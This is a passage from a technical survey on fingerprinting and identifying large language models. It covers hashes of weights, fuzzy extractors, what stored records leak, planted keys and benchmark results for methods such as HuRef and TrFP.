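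Yang and Chen compute another hash that is meant to change as much as possible when the weights change, so that it can locate tampering. They feed the average of each block of weights into a chaotic formula, which turns a tiny change in the input into a completely different output. Sun and colleagues call this purpose integrity verification and note that it usually requires a fragile identifier. An ordinary SHA-256 hash of each block would locate tampering at least as well.

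In *Training-Verifiable and Ownership-Protected Neural Networks*, Deng (2026) turns individual weights into bits. The owner secretly picks the positions of some large weights and finds the median of their absolute values. Each weight whose absolute value is at or above the median gives a 1, and each of the rest gives a 0.

The method then ties these bits to a string that names the owner. It repeats each bit of the owner's string several times and, for each repetition, records the next unused position where the network has that bit. Suppose the network's bits at positions 1 to 6 are 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and the owner's string is 0, 1. With three repetitions, the string becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and the method records positions 2, 3, 6, 1, 4 and 5. If fine-tuning flips the bit at position 3, the recorded positions give 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, but a majority vote within each group of three still gives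 0, 1.

Deng used 128-bit owner strings with eight repetitions and accepted a match if at most 25% of the bits were wrong. After 100 rounds of fine-tuning, at most 12.4% were wrong, and pruning 95% of the weights caused no errors. Reordering a network's channels, which leaves its outputs unchanged, raised the error to about 48%, so a copier can easily defeat the method.

Networks that Deng trained separately, with the same data and settings, had errors of 35.9% to 47.6%. If their bits were unrelated to the original's, the errors should scatter around 50%. The lowest error is 46 wrong bits out of 128, and 128 fair coin flips would give a result that low only about once in 1,000 tries. The networks' bits evidently match more often than chance would explain. This is likely because some layers have larger weights than others in every network with the same architecture, so part of the pattern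 reflects the architecture rather than the training run.

### Random hyperplanes

Another way to get bits from a long vector v is to draw a random vector r of the same length and check which side of the hyperplane r · x = 0 contains v. The bit is 1 if r · v ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise. Repeating this with k random vectors gives k bits.

Two vectors get different bits with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between them. The hyperplane intersects the plane containing both vectors in a line with a random direction, and the bits differ if that line passes between the vectors.

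Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use this method to shorten a refusal vector to 512 bits. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B, converted into shares of flipped bits, roughly agree with the formula:

| Change to the model | Cosine with the original | Flipped bits, predicted | Flipped bits, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized | 0.982 | 6% | 6% |
| Small adapter added | 0.961 | 9% | 12% |
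| Fine-tuned | 0.730 | 24% | 23% |
| Merged | 0.779 | 22% | 25% |

Xu and Sheng compare these hashes by score and warn that such hashes don't inherently resist attackers who deliberately create matches.

None of the hashes described so far is an exact identifier, because even quantizing a model changes some bits of its hash. Coarser rounding makes changes rarer but can't eliminate them. Any rule that maps measurements to different strings has boundaries, and a tiny change can push a nearby measurement across one. For example, rounding to whole numbers turns 3.49 into 3 and 3.51 into 4. Crossing one boundary can also flip several bits. In ordinary binary, moving from level 7 (0111) to level 8 (1000) flips all four.

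### Secure sketches and fuzzy extractors

The solution is to store extra information, called helper data, when first measuring the model, and use it to correct later measurements. The helper data should reveal as little as possible about the measurement, because anyone might read it.

Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008), in *Fuzzy Extractors*, worked out the theory for noisy secrets such as iris scans. They measure secrecy by min-entropy, which depends on the chance that the best possible first guess is right:

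H∞(W) = −log₂ maxᵥ Pr[W = v]

If the best guess is right one time in 1,024, the min-entropy is 10 bits.

A secure sketch is a pair of procedures, SS and Rec. SS takes the original measurement w and produces helper data s. Rec takes a later measurement w′ and s, and tries to reconstruct w. The pair has two guarantees:

- Correctness: if w and w′ differ in at most t positions, then Rec(w′, SS(w)) = w.
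- Security: if W has at least m bits of min-entropy, someone who sees s still has at most a 2^(−m̃) chance of guessing W.

The difference m − m̃ is the entropy loss.

The security guarantee averages the guesser's chance of success over all possible helper data, then takes the logarithm. Dodis and colleagues explain why the order matters. Suppose the helper data reveals a 1,000-bit secret completely half the time and nothing the other half. A guesser succeeds half the time, so the secret has only about 1 bit of min-entropy. Taking the logarithm first and averaging the min-entropies would give (0 + 1,000)/2 = 500 bits.

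A secure sketch recovers the measurement, which may be far from random. A fuzzy extractor goes further and produces a string R that looks random and can serve as a key. It also consists of two procedures:

- Gen(w) produces a string R of ℓ bits and helper data P.
- Rep(w′, P) reproduces R exactly if w′ differs from w in at most t positions.

Its security guarantee is that the pair (R, P) is within statistical distance ε of (U, P), where U is a truly random string of ℓ bits. This means no test can tell R from U with an advantage greater than ε, even if the tester knows P.

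One can build a fuzzy extractor from a secure sketch by applying a randomly chosen hash function to w to produce R. The function must come from a universal family, in which any two different inputs collide with probability 2^(−ℓ). P consists of the sketch s and the number x that identifies the chosen function. To reproduce R, a verifier uses s to recover w and applies the same function.

If w′ is too far from w, the procedures guarantee nothing about the output, so a verifier can also store an ordinary hash of R and compare it with the hash of the recovered string.

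### The code-offset construction

An error-correcting code is a set of equal-length strings, called codewords, chosen so that any two differ in many positions. If a few bits of a codeword change, a decoder can still find the original, because no other codeword is as close. A code corrects every pattern of up to t errors if any two codewords differ in at least 2t + 1 positions.

A watermark can use such a code directly because the owner chooses the string to plant. Luan et al. (2025) encode a model's identifier as a Reed–Solomon codeword and plant it by reordering the dimensions of a transformer.

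The bits of a fingerprint almost never form a codeword, so the code-offset construction picks a codeword at random and stores its difference from the fingerprint. In binary, this difference is the exclusive or (⊕), which gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ.

To enrol a model:

1. Measure the model to get the n-bit string w.
2. Pick a random codeword c.
3. Store s = w ⊕ c as the helper data, and discard c.

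To recover w from a suspect model:

1. Measure the suspect to get w′.
2. Compute c′ = w′ ⊕ s. This equals c ⊕ (w ⊕ w′), so it is the codeword c with an error wherever w′ differs from w.
3. Decode c′ to get c.
4. Compute w = c ⊕ s.

For example, a code of length 6 can have four codewords: 000000, 000111, 111000 and 111111. The decoder takes a majority vote in each half, which corrects any single error.

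| Step | String |
|---|---|
| Original measurement w | 101100 |
| Random codeword c | 111000 |
| Stored helper data s = w ⊕ c | 010100 |
| Later measurement w′, with the third bit flipped | 100100 |
| w′ ⊕ s | 110000 |
| Decoded codeword | 111000 |
| Recovered w = codeword ⊕ s | 101100 |

Someone who sees only s = 010100 knows that w must be s combined with one of the four codewords. That leaves 010100, 010011, 101100 and 101011 out of 64 possible strings, so the helper data has reduced the uncertainty about w from 6 bits to 2.

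In general, publishing s reduces the min-entropy of w by at most n − k bits, because the random codeword adds k bits of uncertainty and s reveals at most n. If the code is linear, one can store n − k parity checks of w instead of s. The difference between these and the parity checks of w′ depends only on which bits flipped, so the decoder can locate those bits. This version loses the same amount of min-entropy but takes less storage.

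### An illustration with HuRef's products

Almost nobody seems to have published a fuzzy extractor for a network's own weights or outputs. Deng's method is the closest, because its list of positions works much like helper data. But the owner's string is public, so anyone who sees the list can work out the network's bits at those positions. The list therefore has to stay secret, whereas a fuzzy extractor's helper data can be public. The following calculation is an illustration, not an experimental result.

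The HuRef products of Zeng and colleagues are a good starting point because reordering hidden units doesn't change them. Together they form a vector of about 100 million numbers. Suppose a verifier reduces this vector to 255 bits using 255 random hyperplanes generated from a public seed.

Suppose also that Alpaca's products have a cosine of 0.9995 with LLaMA-7B's, and that the cosine for Chinese-Alpaca, which had further pretraining in Chinese, is 0.9135. The expected numbers of flipped bits are

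- Alpaca: 255 × arccos(0.9995)/π ≈ 3
- Chinese-Alpaca: 255 × arccos(0.9135)/π ≈ 34
- an unrelated model: 255 × ½ ≈ 128

Even Alpaca would reproduce all 255 bits without correction only about 8% of the time. Now add a BCH code, from a standard family of error-correcting codes. One such code has length 255 and 2¹³¹ codewords, and corrects any 18 errors. The flips are independent, so the binomial distribution gives the chance of recovering the string:

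| Cosine with the enrolled model | Expected flips | Chance of recovering the string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9995 (Alpaca) | 3 | Over 99.99999% |
| 0.992 | 10 | About 99% |
| 0.976 | 18 | Slightly over half |
| 0.9135 (Chinese-Alpaca) | 34 | About 0.1% |
| 0.83 | 48 | Below 1 in 10 million |
| 0 (unrelated) | 128 | About 3 × 10⁻⁵⁰ |

The lowest HuRef score between LLaMA-7B and any of its descendants is 0.83. The code identifies Alpaca almost perfectly, but it nearly always misses Chinese-Alpaca and would also miss the more distant descendant that scored 0.83.

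False matches are extremely unlikely. OPT-6.7B and OPT-30B, the separately trained pair with a HuRef score of 46%, would differ in about 89 bits and match with a probability of roughly 10⁻²⁵. The strict limit of 18 flips makes false matches this rare, and the cryptography doesn't contribute, because a verifier who compared the two hashes directly and accepted up to 18 differences would reach the same verdicts.

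### How many secret bits remain

The extra cryptography is worthwhile only if the string has to stay secret from people who don't have the model. Whether it stays secret depends on how much min-entropy is left.

Start with the best case, in which all 2²⁵⁵ strings are equally likely before anyone sees the helper data. The helper data costs 255 − 131 = 124 bits, which leaves 131. Universal hashing then costs more, as Dodis and colleagues show:

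ℓ = m̃ − 2 log₂(1/ε) + 2

Here m̃ is 131, so the length of the key depends on how close to random it has to be:

| ε | Bits of key |
|---|---|
| 2⁻²⁰ | 93 |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | 53 |
| 2⁻⁶⁴ | 5 |
| 2⁻⁸⁰ | None |

Dodis and colleagues suggest 2⁻⁸⁰ for practical use. The loss is then 158 bits, more than the 131 available. If the measurement were uniform, one could skip the hashing and use the 131-bit message that the random codeword encodes. This is unsafe for a non-uniform measurement because the helper data can leak information about the message.

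Now suppose the 255 bits have only 150 bits of min-entropy. Subtracting 124 for the helper data leaves 26. Someone who sees the helper data might need only about 2²⁶, or 67 million, guesses to find the string. A computer can check that many against a stored hash in minutes. Even with ε = 2⁻¹⁰, which is far too weak for a key, the formula gives only 8 bits. Below 124 bits of min-entropy, the formula guarantees no secrecy.

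A modest bias is enough to reduce the min-entropy of a 255-bit string to about 149 bits. Suppose each bit independently has a two-thirds chance of taking a particular value, which an attacker can learn from other models. The most likely string then has probability (2/3)²⁵⁵, so the min-entropy is 255 × log₂(3/2) ≈ 149 bits. Such a bias is easy to overlook because two unrelated models would still differ in 44% of their bits. With Deng's eight repetitions, a 44% difference would leave about 38% of the bits wrong after the majority vote, which is within the range for the separately trained networks.

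A longer measurement can help. A 128-bit key with ε = 2⁻⁸⁰ requires 286 bits of min-entropy after subtracting the helper data. If each 255-bit block adds 150 bits of new min-entropy, 26 remain after that subtraction, so 11 blocks would be enough. The hard part is showing that the later blocks are still unpredictable. Adding hyperplanes produces more bits, but the min-entropy of their output can't exceed that of the model's weights.

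Nobody knows how much min-entropy a trained network's weights have. The starting weights contribute at most the 64 bits of a PyTorch seed, and far less if the seed is an obvious one. Any further unpredictability must come from the data, the training settings and small numerical differences between runs. For an attacker who knew all of these except the seed, the weights would have at most 64 bits of min-entropy, and the formula would guarantee nothing. Such an attacker might still fail in practice, because testing each seed could mean repeating the whole training run. But that protection depends on the attacker having limited computing power, which the guarantees of Dodis and colleagues do not assume.

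### Where exact strings work and where scores work better

If a model's weights are public, the string can't be secret, because anyone can download the model and compute it. A publisher can still sign the string and use it as a label. If the weights are private, the string can be a key, but only while no outsider has a closely related model. A fuzzy extractor produces the same string from every model within its tolerance, including a thief's copy. If a company lightly fine-tuned a public model and derived a key from the result, anyone who could download the original and read the helper data could derive the same key. Attacks on the helper data are another risk.

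Exact strings therefore suit narrow tasks, such as checking that a private model in storage is still essentially the one a company registered, or recognising a copy after quantization. In the illustration, such a copy would need a cosine of about 0.992 or more for reliable recovery.

Covering a wider family of descendants takes a code that corrects more errors, and its helper data gives away more. These BCH codes all have length 255:

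| Errors corrected | Lowest cosine with about 99% recovery | Bits left of 255 | Bits left of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.992 | 131 | 26 |
| 47 | 0.91 | 29 | 0 |
| 63 | 0.83 | 9 | 0 |

With the code in the last row, an attacker who has only the helper data can narrow the string down to 512 possibilities, even if the original bits were perfectly random. Knowing the string would therefore be poor evidence of having the model. A verifier who measures the suspect model directly would still get very few false matches, but counting differing bits would give the same result without helper data.

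Counting differing bits also works for more distantly related models. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.51, as for the plain weights of Llama-2-7B and Llemma, would differ in about 84 of 255 bits. Unrelated vectors differ in about 128, with a standard deviation of about 8, so 84 is more than five standard deviations lower and clearly indicates a relation. No useful code can guarantee to correct 84 errors, because a code that must correct errors in a quarter or more of its bits can have only a few codewords. Dodis and colleagues show that constructions can correct more errors if they are allowed to fail occasionally, but even then, helper data for 84 random flips would use up about 233 of the 255 bits.

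A score also keeps information that exact recovery discards. The 18-error code fails for both Chinese-Alpaca, with 34 flips, and an unrelated model, with 128, so the result doesn't show that Chinese-Alpaca is a much closer match. A verifier can also adjust a score's threshold after testing more unrelated models, whereas the number of errors a fuzzy extractor corrects is fixed at enrolment.

With fuzzy extractors, a verifier trying to identify an unknown suspect model has to try every record in the library, because each enrolled model has its own helper data. Comparing short hashes directly would be faster.

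Exact matching on pieces of a hash can still speed up a search. Suppose a database divides every 255-bit hash into 15 blocks of 17 bits and indexes each block separately. It then looks up a suspect's 15 blocks and retrieves every model that shares at least one. With the cosines above, it would almost certainly retrieve LLaMA-7B for Alpaca, and would do so about 75% of the time for Chinese-Alpaca. Each unrelated model has about a 1 in 8,700 chance of sharing a block, if its bits are independent and unbiased. A library of 3.19 million models would produce about 365 unrelated candidates, few enough to check using a slower, more accurate score.

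## What stored records reveal

To recognise a model later, a verifier must keep a reference record of it, such as helper data, a feature vector, planted keys or sample answers. Anyone who obtains the record can use it too. The harm this does depends mainly on whether the model's weights are public.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and compute its fingerprint, so keeping the fingerprint secret is pointless. The owner still needs to keep planted keys secret, because the owner chose them and nobody can simply read them off the weights.

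When a model's weights are closed, its fingerprint can harm the developer even if it isn't enough to rebuild the model. If someone offers a stolen copy of the weights for sale, a buyer who has the record can compute the file's fingerprint and confirm that the file is genuine. If a company secretly built its model from a public one, anyone with the record can find the parent by comparing the recorded fingerprint with those of public models. Customers might welcome that, but such a company would have a reason not to register its model.

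Cryptography can't remove these two risks from a public record, because the record exists to recognise copies and relatives. But a registry can keep its records private and limit how many comparisons each user runs.

### What a fuzzy extractor hides

Dodis and colleagues' definition of a fuzzy extractor requires the derived string R to look random to someone who sees the helper data P, but not that the measurement stay hidden.

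In the six-bit example of the code-offset construction, the helper data 010100 left only four possible measurements. In all four, the first bit differs from the second, so anyone who reads the helper data learns this about the actual measurement.

This partial information is enough to find a close parent. In the 255-bit illustration, someone who has only the helper data can measure every public model, combine each result with the helper data and try to decode it. For an unrelated model, the chance that the combined result is within 18 errors of any codeword, and so decodes, is about 1 in 11 billion. If the result for one of the 3.19 million models on Hugging Face decodes, that model is almost certainly a close relative of the private model.

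An attacker can learn more about the measurement if R leaks as well. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena, 2025) gives an example in which the measurement is one of the numbers 0, 1, 4, 5, 8, 9, 12 and 13, all equally likely, and later measurements differ from it by at most 1. R is the number divided by 4, rounded down and written in binary, and the helper data is always 00. This scheme satisfies the definition perfectly, because R is uniform and the helper data is constant. Yet anyone who learns that R is 10 knows that the measurement was 8 or 9.

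Prabhakar and colleagues therefore ask for a stricter property, which they call fuzzy one-wayness, where even someone who has both R and P cannot feasibly find any measurement close to the original. They prove that a fuzzy extractor has this property if it produces R with a one-way hash, a function that nobody can feasibly invert.

To see why, suppose an attacker could find a close measurement and use the recovery procedure to turn it into R. If R were replaced with a truly random string, the attacker could reproduce that string only by inverting the hash. The attacker could therefore distinguish R from a random string, which the definition of a fuzzy extractor rules out. The proof also assumes that close measurements reproduce R reliably, even when an attacker picks them after seeing the helper data.

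### Rebuilding faces from helper data

Prabhakar and colleagues tested fuzzy extractors on face recognition. A network called FaceNet turns a photo into 512 numbers, known as an embedding, and photos of the same person give similar embeddings. Earlier researchers had shown that someone who steals stored embeddings can rebuild the faces, and fuzzy extractors were a proposed defence.

One scheme, Facial-FE, uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, instead of an error-correcting code. It rounds the embedding to the nearest lattice point and stores the offset between the two. For example, if the lattice is the multiples of 10 on a line, the measurement 37.2 rounds to 40 and the stored offset is 2.8.

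Choosing a random lattice point instead doesn't hide this number. If the random point is 170, the offset is 170 − 37.2 = 132.8. An attacker rounds that to 130 and gets 2.8 again. In many dimensions the random point cancels only approximately, but the offset still contains enough information to exploit.

To exploit it, Prabhakar and colleagues trained an image generator to draw a face from the helper data. The attack, called PIPE, learned from photos of 9,177 people. The table gives the share of 1,000 other people for whom the rebuilt face was close enough to pass as the original, by embedding distance:

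| Protection | PIPE | Three earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 85.0% to 99.8% |
| Facial-FE, 8-dimensional lattice | 99.8% | 81.8% to 97.9% |
| Facial-FE, 24-dimensional lattice | 65.1% | 19.3% to 91.6% |
| The same with a random lattice point | 66.5% | 0.8% to 5.5% |
| Snapper-FE | 0.4% | 0.5% to 3.6% |

The fourth row shows why failed attacks are not reliable evidence that a defence works. Someone who had tried only the three earlier attacks would have concluded that randomisation worked.

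Snapper-FE is the researchers' own scheme, and it stores no offset. It cuts the embedding into 21 blocks of 24 numbers, rounds each block to a lattice point, and stores a hash of each point. A new photo matches if at least 4 of its 21 hashes agree. Without an offset to correct errors, accuracy falls. The system accepted 83.5% of genuine photos and had a false-match rate of 4.0%, compared with 91.1% and 0.6% for unprotected embeddings. In a separate test, a majority vote over 25 photos raised the acceptance rate to 93.4% and lowered the false-match rate to 1.3%.

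The security proof for Snapper-FE assumes that every block is hard to predict, even for someone who knows the earlier ones. Each hash has 32 bits, so by the usual formula for universal hashing, a modest security level of ε = 2⁻²⁰ requires 32 + 40 − 2 = 70 bits of min-entropy per block, or 1,470 bits for a face. That seems implausibly high, given that 33 bits are enough to number everyone alive. Prabhakar and colleagues leave measuring the actual min-entropy to future work. Hashing the blocks separately also lets an attacker guess them one at a time, so the researchers suggest hashing several together.

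### What carries over to neural networks

The leak from code-offset helper data also applies to model identifiers, because it comes from the arithmetic and would occur with any kind of measurement. Model identifiers also require a one-way hash.

PIPE's success rates don't carry over to neural networks. PIPE was trained on thousands of faces and only had to produce a picture that resembled the original. A working copy of a model needs its billions of weights, and nobody could reconstruct those from a 255-bit measurement, even with every bit recovered.

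The main secret at risk is the model's ancestry, which one-way hashing does little to protect. A one-way hash keeps a measurement secret only if the measurement is hard to guess. If a private model is a light modification of a public one, an attacker can run the recovery procedure on each public model and see which one reproduces the stored hash.

### Combining several records

The same model may be in several registries, and a company may register each new version. Dodis and colleagues explicitly excluded repeated use from their definition.

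If two records use the same linear code, anyone can check whether the models are close relatives without having either model. Suppose a fine-tuned copy of the model in the six-bit example has the measurement 100100, which differs in the third bit, and its random codeword is 000111. The calculation is:

| Step | String |
|---|---|
| Helper data of the original | 010100 |
| Helper data of the copy, 100100 ⊕ 000111 | 100011 |
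| Exclusive or of the two | 110111 |
| Nearest codeword | 111111 |
| Difference from that codeword | 001000 |

The two random codewords combine into another codeword, which the decoder removes. The remainder shows that the measurements differ only in the third bit. A registry that published such helper data for closed models would also reveal which of them are closely related.

Using a different code for each record prevents this comparison but creates a worse problem. In the 255-bit illustration, each record reveals 124 parity checks of the measurement. Three records of an unchanged model under unrelated codes reveal 372, which would normally determine all 255 bits. Prabhakar and colleagues used this kind of attack on a scheme that draws a new random lattice for every record. Each record gave 120 equations in 180 unknowns, so two records of the same photo were enough. The attack recovered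 the exact embedding for all 1,000 photos they tried.

A reusable fuzzy extractor keeps each string secret even if an attacker sees the records of many related measurements and all the other strings. Panja, Jiang and Safavi-Naini (2024), in *Robust and Reusable Fuzzy Extractors for Low-entropy Rate Randomness Sources*, build one from a method called sample-then-lock, which Ran Canetti and colleagues introduced:

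1. Pick the string R at random.
2. Choose many random subsets of the positions in the measurement.
3. For each subset, turn the bits at those positions into a one-time pad and encrypt a copy of R with it.
4. Store the positions and the encrypted copies.

The verifier recovers R by measuring the model again and trying every subset. This works if at least one subset has no flipped bits, so the record doesn't need to include error-correcting information. The proof by Panja and colleagues holds against attackers with unlimited computing power, but only for measurements whose random subsets stay unpredictable to someone who knows other parts of the measurement.

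The method suits only close copies. If the measurement is a long list of hyperplane bits and each subset has 128 positions, Alpaca's cosine of 0.9995 means that about 1% of bits flip. Each subset then has a 27% chance of having no flipped bits, so 20 subsets would nearly always be enough. With Chinese-Alpaca's cosine of 0.9135, about 13% of bits flip, and the verifier would need roughly 100 million subsets. The secret R is also short. With 20 subsets and a security level of 2⁻⁴⁰, R would be only 39 bits long, even if the measured bits were perfectly random.

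### Altered helper data

An attacker might edit a stored record as well as read it. In *An Improved Robust Fuzzy Extractor*, Kanukurthi and Reyzin (2008) consider a user who derives an encryption key from a secret and a stored seed. An attacker who changes the seed could make the software derive a predictable key. A robust fuzzy extractor detects such changes and outputs no key.

Their construction, before they add error correction, splits the measurement into two halves, a and b, and treats each as a number in a finite field. It picks a random number i and computes

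y = ia + b

The first few bits of y become a tag and the rest become R. The record contains i and the tag. During recovery, the software recomputes y and rejects the record if the tag is wrong. The numbers a and b define a line, and even an attacker who knows R and the tag knows only one point on it. To change i undetected, the attacker would have to know the line's height at another point.

This protection uses up a lot of min-entropy. A measurement of n bits with min-entropy m gives at most m − n/2 − log₂(1/δ) bits of R, where δ is the chance that an altered record goes unnoticed. For 255 bits with 150 bits of min-entropy and δ of one in a million, that is about 2 bits. Correcting 18 errors uses another 124 bits, so none are left for R. Panja and colleagues make sample-then-lock robust by adding an authentication tag over the encrypted copies, but they assume a public random string that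 the attacker can't influence.

A model registry usually doesn't need a robust extractor because it can sign its records, as publishers sign lists of file hashes. Robust extractors are for users who have no trusted public key and must rely on the measurement alone.

### HuRef's picture and its proof

A feature vector has no helper data, but it can contain far more information about the weights. HuRef's products have about 100 million entries, and Zeng and colleagues decided against publishing them because the products could reveal a model's size and the distribution of its parameters. For example, the product M_f can't have more linearly independent rows than the model's width, so if the model is narrower than 4,096, counting those rows gives the width.

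Other feature vectors are much smaller. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* describes a fingerprint that takes up less than 0.3 MiB (about 2.5 million bits). A small vector limits what an attacker can reconstruct, but it still has to be detailed enough to identify related models.

Zeng and colleagues publish a picture of a dog instead. A small network reduces HuRef's products to 512 numbers, and an image generator trained on dog photos turns those into a picture. They trained the small network on random matrices to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so related models get similar dogs. In a test, 72 people looked at descendants' pictures and chose the base model for each from 18 pictures. They were right 94.74% of the time, whereas the numerical score identified all 51 descendants correctly.

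The picture hides most of the detail in the products, but it is designed to let people identify the parent model. Every developer makes these dog pictures with the same public software, so anyone can make pictures for the public models and look for a similar dog.

The owner of a closed model could publish a dog picture that wasn't generated from the model's weights, so HuRef adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The owner first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights and the token embeddings X̂ without disclosing them. The proof then shows that the owner knows weights and embeddings that match the commitment, and that the products and the picture were computed from them. A second kind of proof can give the exact cosine similarity between the private model's products and those of a named open model.

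The proof has several gaps:

- The conditions that Zeng and colleagues list don't require X̂ to be the correct rows of the model's own embedding table. Unless the proof also checks this, a dishonest owner could commit to other vectors and get a different dog.
- The calculation can be honest and still misleading. Moving the learned normalisation scales into neighbouring matrices alters HuRef's products without changing the model's outputs, so an owner could disguise the weights before committing to them.
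- The commitment could be to a model that the company doesn't sell.

Zeng and colleagues address the last problem by letting the public request proofs that the service's answers came from the committed weights. They use zkLLM, a system that Xu and colleagues say can prove a language model's entire computation without revealing its parameters. But each proof covers only one answer, so a provider that produces proofs only on request could run the committed model for those requests and another model for everyone else. *ZKPROV* (2025) also ties each proof to a specific question and answer to prevent reuse, but its proofs concern a model's training data, not its parent model.

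### Using up planted keys

A planted key works only while the copier doesn't know it. An owner who reveals a query and its response in court lets the accused company block the query or train the response away. Other companies can do the same once the key is public. Even a private test is risky, since the query ends up in the host's logs. Nasery and colleagues therefore advise owners to assume the worst case, in which a key becomes public and useless after one test.

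The simplest remedy is to plant many keys and use fresh ones for each test. With 100 keys per test, 8,192 keys are enough for 81 tests. If 60 of the 100 responses match, the scheme's false-match rate is below one in a million by Hoeffding's inequality. An owner can also plant new keys in every release, but this doesn't help with copies of an older release.

Commitments let an owner reveal a few keys and keep the rest secret. The owner hashes each key together with a random number, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. The owner then publishes that hash before releasing the model, so the set of keys can't be changed later. With 8,192 keys, the owner can prove that a given key belongs to the set by showing 13 other hashes, which don't disclose the remaining keys. The random numbers prevent anyone from guessing likely keys and checking them against the hashes.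 A court can choose which keys to test, so the owner can't present only the ones that happened to work.

A trusted verifier can avoid disclosure. The owner gives the keys to a neutral expert, who mixes them with ordinary questions, queries the service and reports only the number of matches. If a court orders the accused company to hand over its weights, the expert can run the test offline, and the company never sees the queries. However, the company has to accept a result it can't fully examine, so it could reasonably ask the expert to run the same keys on several unrelated models.

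Bits hidden in the weights have a similar problem. Anyone who knows the secret matrix knows which way to move the weights to change the message, so an owner who publishes the whole matrix to prove a claim lets others alter every bit of the watermark.

Sample answers usually reveal little about a model, since any customer could collect them. The test questions are more sensitive, because a dishonest relay that has seen examples can recognise them and send them to the genuine model. The ellipse test's reference record reveals more about the model than sample answers do, because it is the model's final layer, which a company with a closed model would want to keep private.

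| Record | What it gives away | Who can exploit it | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper data | Part of the measurement, and close relatives | Anyone with a candidate model or a second record | Reusable scheme, signed records, private registry |
| Hash of the derived string | Whether a candidate is a close relative | Anyone with the helper data and a candidate model | Limits on the number of comparisons |
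| Feature vector | Relatives, and possibly the model's size and weight statistics | Anyone who can fingerprint public models | Smaller vectors, private registry |
| HuRef's picture | The likely base model | Anyone who can generate pictures of public models | Only 512 numbers behind the picture |
| Planted keys | Queries to block and responses to train away | Copiers and hosts | Fresh keys, commitments, trusted verifier |
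| Secret matrix for bits in the weights | How to erase the message | Anyone with a copy of the weights | Trusted verifier |
| Sample answers | The test questions | Relays that swap models | New kinds of question, private records |

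## How identifiers hold up under change and deliberate removal

A stored record is useful only if the verifier can still recognise the model after someone has changed it. Researchers usually test this on models they chose themselves, so their success rates are hard to compare. Shao and colleagues' benchmark, LeaFBench, tests eight fingerprinting methods on the same 149 suspect models.

The suspects belong to seven families with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters: two sizes of Qwen2.5, plus Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2 and TinyLlama. Sixty-five suspects have different weights and include the base models, their instruction-tuned versions, and public descendants made by fine-tuning, adapters, quantization, merging or distillation. The other 84 are the instruction-tuned models with unchanged weights, running with a system prompt, a different sampling temperature, retrieved documents or a simple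 disguise.

The table gives each method's AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen descendant scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

| Method | What it compares | All | Quantized | Adapter | Fine-tuned | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef | Products of weight matrices | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Yoon and colleagues' curves | Spread of the weights in each layer | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
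| REEF | Activations | 0.896 | 0.851 | 0.986 | 0.843 | 0.936 |
| Gradient | Statistics of gradients | 0.798 | 0.749 | 0.772 | 0.731 | 0.818 |
| TRAP | Answers to optimised prompts | 0.712 | 0.743 | 0.661 | 0.619 | 0.670 |
| MET | Samples of answers | 0.654 | 0.589 | 0.509 | 0.505 | 0.568 |
| LLMmap | Answers to hand-picked questions | 0.632 | 0.551 | 0.566 | 0.535 | 0.579 |
| SEF | Average meaning of the answers | 0.581 | 0.534 | 0.532 | 0.542 | 0.578 |

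The two weight comparisons recognise descendants almost perfectly, and their few errors all involve TinyLlama. But seven families form only 21 pairs, which is too few to measure false matches. Yoon and colleagues' curves, the fingerprint behind the Pangu accusation, scored highest, although Chen and colleagues' larger test cast doubt on how well they separate independent models. *Stemma* (2026) tests output-based methods on a harder set, in which three of the seven groups are based on Qwen models with similar architectures and training recipes but different origins.

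The output-based methods scored low partly because of how Shao and colleagues built the benchmark. All nine quantized suspects are copies of instruction-tuned models, but about half of the source models are only pretrained. To match a pretrained Qwen to its quantized chat version, a method must recognise the model after instruction tuning as well as quantization.

The choice of source makes a large difference. For Qwen2.5-14B, TRAP's AUC was 0.504 with the pretrained model as the source and 0.889 with the instruction-tuned one. Shao and colleagues suggest this is because instruction-tuned models answer more consistently. Another likely reason is that 12 suspects in each family are the instruction-tuned model itself under different settings. Output-based methods can often recognise the same weights behind a new prompt, but they are poor at recognising descendants.

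### Ordinary changes, from quantization to merging

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* compares older methods with a new white-box fingerprint called TrFP, which measures how far each layer moves a text's internal vector. If h is the vector before a layer and h′ the vector after it, the relative movement is

ρ = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

For example, a layer that turns (3, 4) into (3, 7) moves a vector of length 5 by a distance of 3, so ρ = 0.6. TrFP also records how ρ changes from one layer to the next and how far the vector has moved from its starting point. It uses only lengths, which stay the same if someone copying the model reorders the vector's entries or rotates the vector.

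The table shows similarity scores for descendants of Llama-2-7B and for a merged model. The last row gives the average score of unrelated models in a separate test on seven families.

| Change | Plain cosine | HuRef | REEF | AttnDiff | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 370 million tokens (Vicuna 1.5) | 0.999 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Training on 13 billion tokens (Chinese-LLaMA-2) | 0.928 | 0.463 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
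| Training on 500 billion tokens (Code Llama) | 0.533 | 0.018 | 0.995 | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| Pruning to 2.7 billion parameters | 0.030 | 0.572 | 0.631 | 0.994 | 0.910 |
| Merging (lowest score with any of three parents) | 0.999 | 0.929 | 0.887 | 0.994 | 0.800 |
| None: unrelated models | 0.034 | 0.003 | 0.728 | 0.751 | 0.248 |

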